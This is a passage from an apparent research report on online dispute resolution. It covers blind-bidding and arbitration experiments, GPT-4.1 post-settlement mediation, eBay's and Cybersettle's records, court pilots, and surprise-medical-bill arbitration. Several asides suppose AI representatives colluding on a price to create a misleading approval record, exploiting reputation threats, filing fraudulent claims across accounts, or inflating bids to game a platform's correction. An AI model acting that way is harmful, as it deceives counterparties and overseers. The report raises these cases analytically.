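The restraint raised the pair's combined earnings but lowered the plaintiff's. In the low-conflict games without a factor, equilibrium bidding would have earned the plaintiff about 21.7 points a round and the defendant 10.8, a total of 32.5. The students earned a total of 37.6, of which the plaintiffs received only 15.7.

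If one of those plaintiffs had used a machine that chose the most profitable demand each time, it would have earned roughly 20 points a round against the defendants in Lyon, who bid slightly below their limits. That would have been a gain of about 4 points for its principal, while the defendants bidding against it would have lost more than twice as much. If every plaintiff had used one, the settlement rate would have dropped from about 76 percent to below 60 percent. A machine that bids more profitably can thus fail to settle disputes that people would settle, and its principal would still have a good reason to use it.

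It is less clear why the plaintiffs held back. Gabuthy and Marchand compare them to bidders in auctions where the winner pays their own bid. Those bidders tend to bid above the equilibrium to raise their chance of winning. Risk aversion would have a similar effect. Inexperience seems to be part of the reason, since plaintiffs demanded about 3 points less in the first ten rounds than later. An AI agent can practice for far more than forty rounds.

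An insurer's claims department also has far more practice than a student, so the Lyon rates may overstate what human professionals would achieve. Because the students kept meeting members of the same small groups, Gabuthy and Marchand count only four independent observations in each condition, despite 800 pairings. The drop in defendants' bids under the factor is large enough to be credible even with so few observations, but the differences of a few points between settlement rates are much less reliable.

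### Letting people revise bids, or letting software correct them

Real settlement sites often give the parties another chance when their bids fail to meet. Hakimov (2026), in *Online Dispute Resolution*, registered a much larger trial of such features, which ran online in June 2026. Hakimov planned to recruit 3,200 people, 800 for each of four procedures. In each of four rounds, two people tried to divide 100 points, worth 2 pence each. Each person had a private fallback of 0 to 100 points, which they would receive if the pair failed to agree.

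- In direct bargaining, people exchanged offers freely and could change or withdraw them. After the first minute, the software could end the talks at random.
- In the one-shot procedure, each person requested a share. If the requests added up to 100 or less, the software recommended giving each person their request plus half of whatever remained. Either person could refuse.
- In the revision procedure, people whose requests added up to more than 100 could each submit one new request.
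- In the algorithmic procedure, the software responded to incompatible requests by estimating each person's fallback. It then recommended a division based on those estimates, provided they added up to 100 or less.

The estimates came from a regression on data from the one-shot procedure, which related people's requests to their actual fallbacks. Suppose two people request 60 and 50, and the regression puts their fallbacks at 52 and 38. That leaves 10 of the 100 points to share equally, so the software recommends 57 and 43. Both people would do better than their fallbacks if the estimates were right, and either could refuse if the estimates were wrong.

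Hakimov added a fifth procedure, with another 600 people, in which the software cut requests by one and a half times as much as in the ordinary correction. The software can then recommend a division in some cases where it would otherwise recommend none. If the ordinary estimates of the fallbacks are accurate in those cases, at least one person has to refuse, because there is nothing to gain from agreeing. The stronger correction can therefore help only when the estimates are too high.

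Hakimov has published no settlement rates or earnings from the trial. The only result in the registration is that initial requests did not differ significantly between the one-shot and algorithmic procedures. That is somewhat surprising after Lyon, because people who expect software to discount their requests have a reason to inflate them. The sample was large enough to detect a fairly small difference, so substantial inflation seems unlikely.

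Participants in Hakimov's experiment may not have understood what the software would do with their requests. In Lyon, the experimenters explained the exact rule, and students using the factor could see the lowest or highest opposing bid that would still produce a settlement. Hakimov's participants played only four rounds, and they can't have known the exact size of the correction, because the instructions stayed the same when the correction grew by half. An AI representative that used the same platform thousands of times could work out the correction from its results and inflate its requests to match. If the platform re-estimated its regression from those inflated requests, it would correct them more heavily, which would give bidders a reason to inflate further. Hakimov had planned to retrain the software on requests from the algorithmic procedure, but dropped the plan because those requests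 looked so similar to the originals. Nobody has tested this kind of retraining with bidders who know the rule.

Results from two related trials would also help. Hakimov and colleagues have posted no results from their experiment on one-issue and two-issue disputes, though they finished collecting the original data in July 2023. Their experiment could show whether people bid honestly when a second issue makes honesty their best strategy. In *An experiment on algorithmic mediation*, Dinc, Kesten and Özyurt (2026) plan to compare an algorithmic mediator with free bargaining among 480 people, half of whom will see cues to their counterpart's gender. That trial runs until March 2027.

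### Talks before and after final offers

Arbitration always produces an outcome, so experimenters measure how often the parties settle before arbitration. In final-offer arbitration, the timing of the settlement talks matters a great deal. The parties can negotiate first and file their final offers only if the talks fail, or they can file first and then negotiate knowing both offers.

Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024), in *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, compared both versions of final-offer arbitration with conventional arbitration, in which the arbitrator can award any amount. In the experiment, 204 students at the University of Alabama played 1,530 negotiations. The claimant knew whether their case was weak or strong, while the payer knew only that one case in three was strong. A computer played the arbitrator. Its preferred award fell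 between $0.50 and $3.00 in a weak case and between $2.50 and $5.00 in a strong one. The payer made a single settlement offer, and if the claimant refused it, arbitration cost each of them $0.75.

| Procedure | Cases that went to arbitration | Equilibrium prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional arbitration | 41% | 33% |
| Final-offer, talks first | 56% | 33% |
| Final-offer, offers filed first | 37% | 25% |

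The gap between 41 and 37 percent could be chance, but talks before filing clearly produced the most disputes.

This happens because refusing to settle can change the payer's final offer. Under conventional arbitration, a claimant with a weak case expects an award of $1.75 and a cost of $0.75, so any offer above $1.00 is worth taking. If the talks come before final offers, a claimant who refuses appears to have a strong case, and the payer should then file a generous final offer of $2.50 to avoid losing to a much higher one. A claimant with a weak case can exploit this by refusing too. Arbitration against a $2.50 offer is worth $1.80 to that claimant after costs, so the payer has to offer at least $1.80 in the talks to settle.

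Many payers did not see this. About 35 percent of their offers were below $1.80, and claimants with weak cases refused roughly three-quarters of those. In conventional arbitration, where a payer can find the minimum with one subtraction, 5 percent of offers were too low.

Filing final offers first helps because the offers give payers information about the claimant's case. Claimants with strong cases file high offers. Some with weak cases bluff by doing the same, but payers still become more willing to make high settlement offers. Under this procedure, 54 percent of strong cases went to arbitration, compared with 86 to 88 percent under the other two.

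Better calculation would therefore reduce settlements in blind bidding, which settled more cases than equilibrium predicts because plaintiffs were less exploitative than they could have been. It would increase them in final-offer arbitration with talks first, which settled fewer than predicted because payers got a difficult calculation wrong. If AI representatives on both sides could do that calculation, and expected each other to do it, they might bring the dispute rate down from 56 percent towards 33 percent. They would also have to avoid turning down good offers. In all three procedures, claimants with weak cases refused about a quarter of the offers that would have left both sides better off than arbitration, apparently because they wanted a larger share.

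The disadvantage of talking first also appears in other designs. In *Dispute Resolution in the Signaling Model* (Pecorino, Solomon and Van Boening, 2025), the informed claimant makes the settlement demand instead. Final-offer arbitration with talks before filing again led to the most disputes, 10 percentage points more than conventional arbitration. Earlier experiments, which Dorobiala and colleagues review, gave both sides the same information and found 5 to 12 percentage points more disputes under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration. Talks came first in all of those experiments, so the extra disputes may have been due to timing rather than to final-offer arbitration in general. Results for filing first are less consistent. It did slightly better than conventional arbitration when the payer made the offer and slightly worse when the claimant did.

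Designers can't safely rely on theory alone to fix these procedures. Dickinson (2004), in *A comparison of conventional, final offer, and combined arbitration for dispute resolution*, tested a hybrid of conventional and final-offer arbitration whose rules should, in theory, bring the parties' final offers together. In the laboratory, it produced more disputes than either procedure alone. Confidence can also hinder agreement. Kim, Promi and colleagues (2025), in *Final Offer Arbitration with Asymmetric Evidence*, found that people became more aggressive as the arbitrator's preferences shifted in their favor.

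A platform that used final-offer arbitration for AI representatives could require them to file and exchange offers before they negotiate. This would take almost no extra effort. The American Arbitration Association's default rules already have the parties exchange final offers two weeks before the hearing.

### Improving a deal after the parties have made it

Software can also help parties improve a settlement they have already reached. The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed this kind of improvement in 1985 and called it a "post-settlement settlement". A neutral third party learns what each side wants and suggests a replacement, but the original deal stands unless both sides accept.

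The order matters because it makes some secrets less risky to reveal. A buyer who urgently needs a web address for a product launch will hide the deadline while the price is still being negotiated, since the seller could use it to charge more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can safely ask for a quick transfer.

In Yang and Nyarko (2026), *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a fictional web address. In half of the experiment, the deal a pair reached was final. In the other half, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately for three minutes. The model could read the negotiation transcript but not the person's confidential instructions, though people could paste in whatever they liked. A second instance of the model used both interviews to write a replacement deal.

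Both people accepted the replacement in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87 percent. The model left the price unchanged in 73 pairs and lowered it in two. It added other terms, mostly on when and how the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 16 percent of these pairs had included anything besides a price in their original deals. On a seven-point scale, people who had gone through the procedure rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64, compared with 4.90 for those who had not. They also rated it as fairer, but no clearer or easier to carry out.

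Older software did far worse. Yang and Nyarko describe a study of Inspire, a web-based negotiation system, in which 163 pairs reached deals that could have been better for both sides, and only 21 pairs (about 13 percent) improved them. In a still older system, three of 14 such pairs improved their deals. Both systems calculated better packages from numerical preferences people had stated before negotiating. By the end, some people's preferences had changed, and taking up a suggestion meant reopening a negotiation they had just finished. GPT-4.1 waited until after the deal to ask people what they wanted, and left them only a yes-or-no decision.

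Comparing 87 percent with 13 percent still exaggerates the difference between the two systems. Only 52 of the 163 pairs on Inspire entered the improvement phase, and 40 percent of those improved their deals. Yang and Nyarko, by contrast, put every treated pair that reached a deal through the interviews. Much of the newer system's advantage may therefore come from making the procedure automatic and easy, which is useful but doesn't require a better negotiator.

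The two studies also measure improvement differently. Inspire could score each deal against the preferences that people had entered, so an improvement meant a higher score. Yang and Nyarko count acceptances and take them as evidence that the new deals left at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Acceptance is decent evidence of that when people understand the terms and care about them. But these people were playing roles for a base payment of $3 and a bonus of up to $3, and the experimenters had told them beforehand that the AI would look for "win-win improvements". Someone in that position might well approve a list of harmless terms. The satisfaction ratings have a similar weakness, as Yang and Nyarko acknowledge, because the comparison group had no interview, and some of the difference may reflect people's enjoyment of being interviewed.

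An experiment with scored outcomes had more modest results, although it tested mediation during a dispute rather than improvement afterwards. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played a seller in a dispute with an AI buyer over a sports jersey, a refund and some hostile reviews. The pair had either no mediator, an inexperienced human or a mediator built on OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and each mediator could see how much both sides valued every issue. The AI mediator reduced negative emotion more than the humans did and suggested more trade-offs. In disputes with more to trade, its advantage in turning those trade-offs into points for the two sides was only marginally significant. The sellers' priorities before and after the dispute were only moderately correlated, which fits the complaint that older software relied on outdated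 preferences.

Parties who feel calmer or happier have not necessarily reached a better deal. A stronger test of Yang and Nyarko's procedure would assign points to the non-price terms, give the comparison group an interview without a proposal afterward, and check later whether people carried out the terms they accepted.

A further experiment would also need more than one scenario. The web-address case comes from a negotiation exercise used for teaching, and the two sides could agree on a price in a few messages while discussing almost nothing else. That left a language model plenty to add, but it would have much less to add in a dispute purely about money.

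Repeated dealings pose a harder problem, because the replacement deal can reveal what a party said in a confidential interview. If it adds a very early transfer date, the seller can guess that the buyer was in a hurry. That hardly matters between strangers who have already agreed on the price. But a retailer that learned a supplier was in a hurry could use this in next month's negotiation, and a supplier who foresaw that would have reason to hide it in the interview too.

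## Operating records of online settlement platforms and courts

Everyone in the last section's experiments submitted bids, because the experimenters paid them to. A real platform first has to get the other side to respond. Platforms varied enormously in their success at this, and their success seems to have depended little on the quality of their bargaining software.

### How eBay handled a case

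On eBay, a buyer with a complaint first filled in a form, stating whether the item had failed to arrive or didn't match its listing, and the outcome they wanted. Software then wrote the buyer's first message to the seller. Rule explains that his team didn't give buyers a free text box at this point because they were often angry, and an exchange that began badly rarely recovered. Sellers could write freely from the start. They already had the money and wanted to avoid bad feedback, so they had more reason to be polite.

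According to eBay's help pages, the seller could refund the buyer, supply tracking details, offer something else such as a replacement part, or pass the case to eBay. *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014) reports that if the two sides had not solved the problem within three business days, the buyer could escalate it to eBay's staff, who decided within 48 hours whether the buyer would get back the price and the original shipping. The decision covered nothing else, so if a faulty phone started a fire in the buyer's home, eBay would refund the phone and leave any claim for the fire damage to the courts.

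eBay could also make its decisions stick. It bought the payment company PayPal in 2002, and its guarantee covered only buyers who had used an approved payment method. PayPal could freeze the account of a seller who refused to cooperate, so a winning buyer did not have to chase the seller for the money. This worked only if the seller had not already emptied the account, as Edwards and Wilson, in *Redress and alternative dispute resolution in cross-border e-commerce transactions*, point out. In 2009 eBay began moving disputes about its own sales from PayPal to an eBay team, LiveAuctioneers reported.

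Complaints about unpaid auction bids followed a different procedure that needed almost no staff. The seller reported the bid, and the buyer had seven days to pay, show that they had already paid, or ask to cancel. A seller who got no satisfactory answer could record a strike against the buyer. Software automatically granted every buyer's first appeal, though eBay didn't tell buyers that it would, and Rule says that 98 percent of appeals were first appeals. A mistake usually cost the seller only eBay's fee of 1 or 2 percent of the price.

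Some of the team's best results came from preventing disputes. Many buyers and sellers argued over who should pay to return an item, so eBay had sellers state their return terms in more detail in their listings. Filings about returns fell by almost 30 percent in the next quarter.

### Where the figure of 60 million comes from

Writers on online dispute resolution often repeat that eBay handles 60 million disputes a year and that software resolves 90 percent of them without staff. The first number traces back to Rule, who gave it without a source in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (2012) and repeated it with coauthors in 2014. In 2017 Rule cited a 2015 BBC story for the number, although he had published it three years before that story. Tsurel, Doron and colleagues then cited Rule in *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (2020), although three of them worked at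 eBay.

The number also stayed the same when it should have grown. Del Duca and colleagues write that eBay's disputes were increasing along with its transactions, which grew by about 13 percent a year. At that rate, 60 million disputes in 2012 would have become about 110 million by 2017. The figure may well have been right for some year around 2010, when Rule could see the internal data, but the later citations add no evidence for it. Rule's claim that this was many times the caseload of the US court system is weaker because his comparison covers only civil cases in federal district courts, about 294,000 a year, and Americans file far more cases in state courts.

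The 90 percent figure and Tsurel and colleagues' statement that people resolve most disputes probably refer to different sets of cases, although they seem to conflict. Del Duca and colleagues put unpaid bids alone at tens of millions of cases a year, nearly all of which software handled. Buyers and sellers settled many other cases by messaging each other. eBay's staff could therefore have decided a small share of all disputes but most of those that needed a ruling, which are the ones Tsurel and colleagues studied.

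ChannelX's *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015) reports that eBay confirmed using algorithms to settle cases that met specific criteria. In an example from Tsurel and colleagues, the system automatically ruled for the buyer because the tracking number showed that the parcel had not moved.

eBay's record is therefore good evidence that software can close huge numbers of cases when one side doesn't answer or a database holds the relevant fact. It says much less about how software would bargain over a disputed fact or a price.

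### What buyers did after a dispute

Two studies of the company's data reached opposite conclusions about whether disputes drove buyers away. Rule compared buyers' spending in the three months before and the three months after a given month. Tsurel and colleagues counted the purchases of 532,552 buyers in the seven weeks before and after a dispute.

| Buyers | Later spending as a share of earlier spending (Rule) | Later purchases as a share of earlier purchases (Tsurel and colleagues) |
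| --- | --- | --- |
| Had no dispute | 108% | Not measured |
| Agreed with the seller | 117% | Not measured |
| Won a ruling | 114% | 86% |
| Lost a ruling | Above 108% | 82% |
| Waited more than six weeks | Below 108% | Not measured |

Rule concluded that a dispute usually made buyers more loyal, even if they lost, because they learned that eBay would deal with problems. But Tsurel and colleagues found that both winners and losers bought less afterwards. In their data, 12 percent of losers bought nothing in the next seven weeks, compared with 9 percent of winners.

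The studies may disagree partly because one measured money and the other measured purchases. A more basic problem is that a dispute requires a purchase, so disputes tend to arise when people are buying a lot. If a buyer is in a temporary burst, such as Christmas shopping, purchases will fall afterwards with or without a dispute. Tsurel and colleagues did see buying rise just before disputes. If a fairly new user is buying more every month, spending will be higher after a dispute even if the dispute had no effect. Rule's effect was much stronger among people filing their first dispute, which fits this explanation about as well as his own.

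Comparing winners with losers doesn't solve the problem, because the losers include buyers whom eBay suspected of fraud, and the slow cases may have been unusually complicated. Rule calls his comparison a "backward-looking A/B test", but the definition in his footnote requires random assignment. eBay could have run a real test by refunding a random half of its borderline claims. Apart from chance differences, the groups would have differed only in whether they got the refund, so any large gap in their later spending would have been an effect of the refund.

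The penalty for delay is the result that matters most for AI representatives, since they could make negotiations much faster. But it comes from less than 1 percent of the accounts in Rule's study, and those accounts were probably unrepresentative. Satisfaction surveys would not have been a good substitute, because Rule found that people's satisfaction depended on whether they won, and that a company could raise its scores for a while by paying more claims.

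### Occasional buyers against regular sellers

In Tsurel and colleagues' sample of 72,023 eBay disputes, when eBay's staff ruled clearly for one side, they ruled for the seller 59.6 percent of the time. The sample leaves out settlements and cases that one side lost by not responding. A seller with a weak case could refund the buyer, so the cases that reached a ruling were probably stronger for sellers than the average complaint. The 59.6 percent figure therefore doesn't show that the staff favored sellers.

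Tsurel and colleagues also trained a model that predicted the rulings correctly 86 percent of the time. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model given only seller information scored 0.85, while one given only buyer information scored 0.64. Perhaps sellers affect the merits of a dispute more, because they write the listing and ship the item. Sellers also have longer records, with eleven times as many transactions as buyers on average.

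A long record could count against a buyer too. One buyer paid $142.99 for a phone and claimed to have received an empty box. Although the seller had been through more than 2,000 disputes, eBay's employee ruled for the seller after noticing that the buyer had eight open claims about empty boxes, all for similar items. Someone who used AI representatives to file such claims through many accounts would be harder to catch, unless the platform also tracked which agent had filed them.

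Buyers tended to do worse if their first message used almost any of the researchers' 21 politeness strategies, whether friendly or rude. This may be because buyers with strong cases simply stated the facts. The results give no evidence that a more charming representative would win more refunds.

Repeat players had one clear disadvantage, which was that buyers could threaten their reputation. Car dealers on eBay complained that some buyers admitted the car matched its listing but threatened to leave negative feedback unless they got something extra. Rule explains that a bad review could cost a dealer more than $1,000 in lost sales, because dealers sold perhaps ten cars a month and the review stayed visible for a long time. The buyer had little reputation to lose, and the dealer usually gave in. An AI representative that tried many tactics on behalf of occasional buyers could easily discover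 this one.

### Cybersettle and the City of New York

eBay's buyers mostly wanted a refund, whereas Cybersettle's users were arguing over an amount. Suppose an injured claimant's secret figures for the three rounds were $40,000, $34,000 and $28,000, and the city's were $15,000, $20,000 and $25,000. Under the terms that Cybersettle offered in 2000, the first two rounds would fail and the third would settle the case at $26,500.

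New York City was Cybersettle's main client and used it for personal injury claims, according to *Cybersettle and the Value of Online Dispute Resolution*, a post on the dispute resolution blog Indisputably. The city reported that the service had reduced its backlog, but it had a reason to defend its purchase, and the post gives no settlement rate or savings. Edwards and Wilson similarly attribute the claim that Cybersettle handled many cases successfully to the company itself.

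A lawyer who brought many claims against the city, however, told Indisputably that he liked Cybersettle but that he and the city's claims adjuster agreed on a figure before typing it in. The software returned the same number, which the adjuster could cite if anyone asked why he had settled for that amount.

One lawyer's account can't show how often lawyers and adjusters agreed before bidding. But whenever they did, Cybersettle's records would show a successful blind bid although nobody had bid blindly. *Efficiency of Online Dispute Resolution*, an economic analysis of Cybersettle's procedure, concludes that it creates "crucial inefficiencies", which fits the theoretical prediction that parties bid strategically under its rule. Those who agreed beforehand avoided that problem because they weren't really using the procedure to negotiate.

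Firms might use AI representatives in the same way. A manager nervous about letting an agent settle claims could require it to send every deal through a neutral site, only to have a record that outside software had approved the price. Two agents could easily agree on a number before submitting it. The site's settlement rate would then be very weak evidence about its bidding rule.

The lawyer also told Indisputably that he now accepted smaller claims because the city resolved them faster and with less litigation. Easier settlement may therefore have brought in new claims as well as resolving existing ones.

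### Online negotiation in small-claims courts

A court can enter a default judgment against a defendant who never responds, which is common in small claims. In Franklin County, Ohio, more than 40 percent of about 6,000 small claims a year ended this way. Some of those defendants surely owed the money, but others may have had a defence that was not worth taking a day off work to present.

In October 2016 the court began offering online negotiation in cases that the city of Columbus brought over unpaid income tax. Defendants learned of this option from a postcard sent with the summons. They could start by proposing a discounted lump sum or a payment plan, or by disputing the debt, and then exchange messages with the city attorney's office from a phone. A mediator took part only if both sides wanted one.

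In *Platform Procedure*, Prescott and Sanchez (2020) compared the change in defaults among these tax cases with the change among other small claims, which were not eligible for the platform. They estimated that offering it lowered the chance of default by 14.4 percentage points, or by 8.8 points once they also controlled for defendants' characteristics. Both had an interest in the project. Prescott cofounded the company that built the platform and owns a stake in it, and Sanchez managed the court's small-claims division.

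The raw figures show a much smaller change. The default rate in closed tax cases fell by about 3.5 percentage points, to 45.4 percent, while the rate in other cases stayed at 46.7 percent. The larger estimates adjust for how defaults would otherwise have changed over time. Prescott and Sanchez report that without any such adjustments, the effect is smaller and only weakly significant.

Only 134 of 2,205 eligible defendants (6 percent) used the platform, which makes the larger estimates harder to believe. Among the 1,616 eligible cases that had closed, 90 involved the platform, and 20 of those ended in default. Even if the other 70 defendants would all have defaulted without the platform, their use of it could explain a drop of only 4.3 percentage points in the default rate. Prescott and Sanchez acknowledge the puzzle and suggest that online settlements may have left the city and the court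 more time for other cases, or that the postcard may have made the court seem more approachable, in which case the postcard reduced defaults more than the negotiating software did.

Of the 134 defendants who used the platform, 55 reached an agreement there. Prescott and Sanchez could not reliably measure whether outcomes became more accurate, so their study can't show whether individuals did as well as the city. They found little sign that the effect on defaults differed between individuals and businesses, or between richer and poorer neighborhoods.

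An AI representative could answer a summons in seconds, but someone has to appoint it first, and a defendant who ignores the postcard will not do that. AI representatives would make more difference if people already had an assistant that read their mail and could ask whether they wanted it to respond.

Manhattan's civil court added blind bidding to the same software in January 2021. Wilmet (2021), in *New York Court Launches ODR Pilot Program for Small Claims Cases*, reports that the court automatically referred disputes of up to $10,000 over goods and services, mostly between people without lawyers. Each side entered a secret figure, and if the figures overlapped, the software proposed the midpoint. In the court's example, figures of $800 and $200 led to a proposal of $500. The parties could refuse the proposal and try an online chat, then a mediator, then a trial. Wilmet wrote a month after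 the launch, too early to report results.

Letting people refuse a settlement protects them from one that is worse for them than a trial, which Cybersettle's rule could produce. But it also undermines the secrecy of the bids. A claimant who entered $200 and then sees a proposal of $500 can work out that the defendant offered $800, and could then refuse and ask for $750 in the chat. Many people would not think of this, but an AI representative could make the calculation every time.

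Evidence from other court programs is limited. Jennifer Shack reviewed the research in 2020 for the blog that carried Wilmet's article. In one small-claims pilot, 47 percent of cases ended in agreement, but only 18 parties answered a survey, and 23 percent of respondents thought the outcome was fair. Participants in a Dutch study of online divorce procedures were more positive, rating the fairness of the procedure 4.27 out of 5 and the fairness of the outcome 3.91.

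### Europe's little-used platforms

The European Union tried twice to give consumers a neutral place to take complaints about online purchases. The first attempt, ECODIR, opened in 2001. It was free and publicly funded, with no money from sellers, so it avoided the usual suspicion that a business controls the process. It still "failed to attract any significant number of users", according to a study that Edwards and Wilson quote. A similar service in Milan received 90 requests in about three years and produced 15 agreements.

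The second platform, which opened to consumers in February 2016, had more legal support. Online sellers in Europe had to link to it, as Steiner reported for the trade site EcommerceBytes. The platform passed complaints to dispute-resolution bodies in the member states and decided none itself. *Law, Technology and Dispute Resolution* (Koulu, 2018) reports just over 46,000 complaints since the launch, in a market of 500 million consumers. That is about one complaint for every 11,000 people over roughly two years. The EU stopped accepting new complaints in March 2025 and closed the platform that July.

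Lack of awareness may explain some of ECODIR's failure, but cost can't, and bias probably can't either. The compulsory link was a sensible response to low awareness, but a link gives sellers no reason to answer complaints, and consumers have little reason to file a complaint if they expect no answer.

### Why the other side responded

The clearest comparison comes from eBay, where users could once choose between two services for the same kind of dispute. SquareTrade, an outside company, offered negotiation and mediation. It could find against someone who failed to respond, but the winner had almost no way to collect. PayPal could freeze the other side's account. Edwards and Wilson report a 2005 survey of 400 British eBay users, about two-thirds of whom had had a problem with a transaction. Only 8 percent of sellers and 3 percent of buyers had used SquareTrade's mediation or assisted negotiation.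 In follow-up interviews, many experienced users said they preferred PayPal's process because of its power over accounts.

Arbitration over internet domain names also owes much of its success to control over the disputed asset. Trademark owners use it against people who register their brands in bad faith, and everyone who registers a .com address agrees to it in advance. If the trademark owner wins, the company that manages the registration transfers the name, even if the loser doesn't cooperate. Trademark owners had brought 12,122 cases by January 2007, although each one cost at least $1,000.

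Enforcement did not get both sides to take part, however. In a 2002 study that Edwards and Wilson cite, the person who had registered the name failed to respond in 52 percent of decided cases, and the trademark owner won 96 percent of those. Edwards and Wilson accept the study's explanation that most of these people had no defence. That is plausible for obvious cases of bad faith, but the record doesn't include the absent party's side. A platform's results can therefore be a poor guide to what two active negotiators would agree on, even if it settles nearly every case it receives.

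eBay sellers had reason to answer complaints because ignoring one could mean losing the sale price and getting a bad review, and answering took only a few clicks. Defendants in Ohio also faced a penalty for silence, but a court judgment is slower than a reversed payment and less certain to cost them money. The EU's platform imposed no comparable penalty on European sellers.

AI representatives will make responding almost effortless. This should help most where people stayed silent because answering was tedious or intimidating, as some of the tax defendants probably did, and much less where the other side had nothing to lose by staying silent. A firm in that position could have its agent answer every complaint within seconds and never offer any money. Response rates would still be high, so anyone evaluating such a platform should count the payments people receive.

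## Federal data on mass arbitration of surprise medical bills

In the US federal process for surprise medical bills, a party that doesn't respond by a deadline can lose automatically. The process provides better evidence than the blind-bidding sites did, because federal agencies publish both sides' offers and the winner for each decision. Outsiders can therefore see how parties behave when real money is at stake and an arbitrator must choose between two figures.

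### From bill to award

A surprise bill comes from a provider whom the patient could not avoid, or did not know was outside their insurer's network, such as an outside anesthesiologist at an in-network hospital. These providers used to charge patients whatever the insurer left unpaid. The No Surprises Act, which Congress passed in 2020, banned this for emergency care, for outside doctors at in-network facilities and for air ambulances. Insurers and providers now have to agree on the price between themselves. Anthem Blue Cross and Blue Shield's *Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over alleged abuse of the process, and the Congressional Research Service's *No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Data Analysis* (2025) describe the steps:

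1. The insurer makes a first payment, or refuses to pay, within 30 days.
2. A provider who wants more has 30 business days to request a negotiation, which lasts another 30 business days.
3. If the talks fail, the provider has four business days to file a dispute through the federal portal. Insurers can file too, but almost never do.
4. An arbitrator takes the case. About 15 private firms hold federal certification for this work, and the provider gets the first choice among them.
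5. Each side submits one final offer.
6. The arbitrator picks one of the two offers unchanged, normally within 30 business days.

Insurers have 10 days to respond once a dispute has an arbitrator, according to *How a Texas couple is getting rich off out-of-network medical bills* (Bannow, 2026). If only one side has sent an offer and paid its fees, the arbitrator must rule for that side, which is called a default award.

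Each party pays the government a fee, which was $115 until June 2026 and is now $15. The loser also pays the arbitrator $425 to $800 for a single dispute in 2026. Providers can put several similar services into one "batched" dispute.

The arbitrator has to consider a benchmark, officially the "qualifying payment amount". This is the insurer's median in-network rate in 2019 for the same service in the same area, adjusted for inflation. The arbitrator also considers things like the provider's training and experience, but not the provider's usual charges.

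### The record since 2022

Officials expected about 17,000 disputes a year, plus about 5,000 over air ambulances, according to Hoadley and Watts's *The Substantial Costs Of The No Surprises Act Arbitration Process*. The federal portal received 679,156 disputes in 2023, 1.46 million in 2024 and about 2.6 million in 2025. *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs*, also by Hoadley and Watts, reports another 1.75 million in the first half of 2026.

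The best source for 2025 is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that opened the portal. CMS's *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* reports that "providers" filed 76 percent of disputes in the second half of the year. Hospitals and other facilities filed the other 24 percent, though some news reports imply that insurers did.

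Ten filers brought about two-thirds of those disputes. The top three by number of disputes were HaloMD, a company that files on behalf of doctors, and two physician-staffing groups, Team Health and SCP Health. But Radiology Partners ranked first by number of individual services in 2025, with 30 percent, presumably because it puts many scans into each dispute.

The table shows the share of decisions that providers won. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the Congressional Research Service, and those for 2025 come from CMS.

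| Period | Disputes filed | Provider won, all decisions | Provider won, both sides took part | Provider won, one side defaulted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 679,156 | 80% | about 85% | 57% |
| 2024 | 1.46 million | 85% | about 85% | 83% |
| January–June 2025 | 1,186,812 | 88% | 87% | 91% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,372,563 | 85% | 84% | 90% |

Hoadley, Watts and colleagues, in *The No Surprises Act IDR Process*, put the 2023 figure at 81 percent.

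In 2025, the median award was 445 percent of the benchmark when providers won and 105 percent when insurers won. The top tenth of awards were at least 17 times the benchmark. One plastic surgeon who usually charged $15,000 to $25,000 for a breast reduction won $440,000, according to a letter from the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026).

Hoadley and Watts estimate that the process cost $22.4 billion from 2022 to 2025. Of this, $15.6 billion is the amount by which awards exceeded the benchmark. Another $4.2 billion is less certain, because they multiplied the number of disputes by $857, the amount officials had predicted the two sides would spend preparing their submissions for each dispute. A company that files thousands of similar disputes a month probably spends much less on each.

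In August 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the way insurers calculate the benchmark (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *5th Circuit strikes down No Surprises billing benchmark in win for providers*). Insurers had included "ghost rates", which are contract prices for services a provider doesn't perform, and had left out bonus payments. ACEP's *Flawed Health Affairs Analysis of Surprise Billing Process* (2026), a reply from the emergency physicians' association, objects to the $22.4 billion estimate for this reason. The objection is fair, but even if true in-network rates were twice the benchmark, the median winning provider would still have received more than twice the true rate.

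### HaloMD and filing at scale

HaloMD, which opened in 2022, takes doctors' disputes through arbitration in return for a share of the winnings. It accounted for 1 percent of the individual services in dispute in 2023 and 27 percent in 2025. In the second quarter of 2025, it filed 22 percent of all disputes. It won 87 percent of its cases in the first quarter of 2025, with a median award of about nine times the benchmark, and 82 percent in the second, with a median award of about eight times the benchmark.

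In *Experts in Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR)*, HaloMD comes close to advertising an AI representative, although it says that legal and financial experts do the negotiating. It promises software that "instantly assesses each case for eligibility", a strategy for each claim based on past outcomes, and negotiation supported by "AI-driven insights". Hoadley and Watts also cite reporting that HaloMD allegedly told employees to move quickly through submissions without verifying the required steps, which suggests that people were still doing much of the filing. HaloMD is therefore better evidence about cheap, standardised filing than about software that negotiates on its own.

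Insurers accuse HaloMD of knowingly filing ineligible disputes. A dispute is ineligible if, for example, the patient has Medicare, a state law governs the bill, or the parties never negotiated. Anthem alleges in its Ohio complaint that HaloMD gave false plan types and negotiation dates to get past the portal's checks, filed large numbers of disputes at once, and often asked for more than the doctors had originally billed. Anthem says HaloMD filed 124 disputes against it in Ohio on December 31, 2024, and that nearly 80 percent were ineligible but cost it more than $608,000. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas says HaloMD filed more than 5,400 overlapping disputes, taking the same services to both federal and state arbitration.

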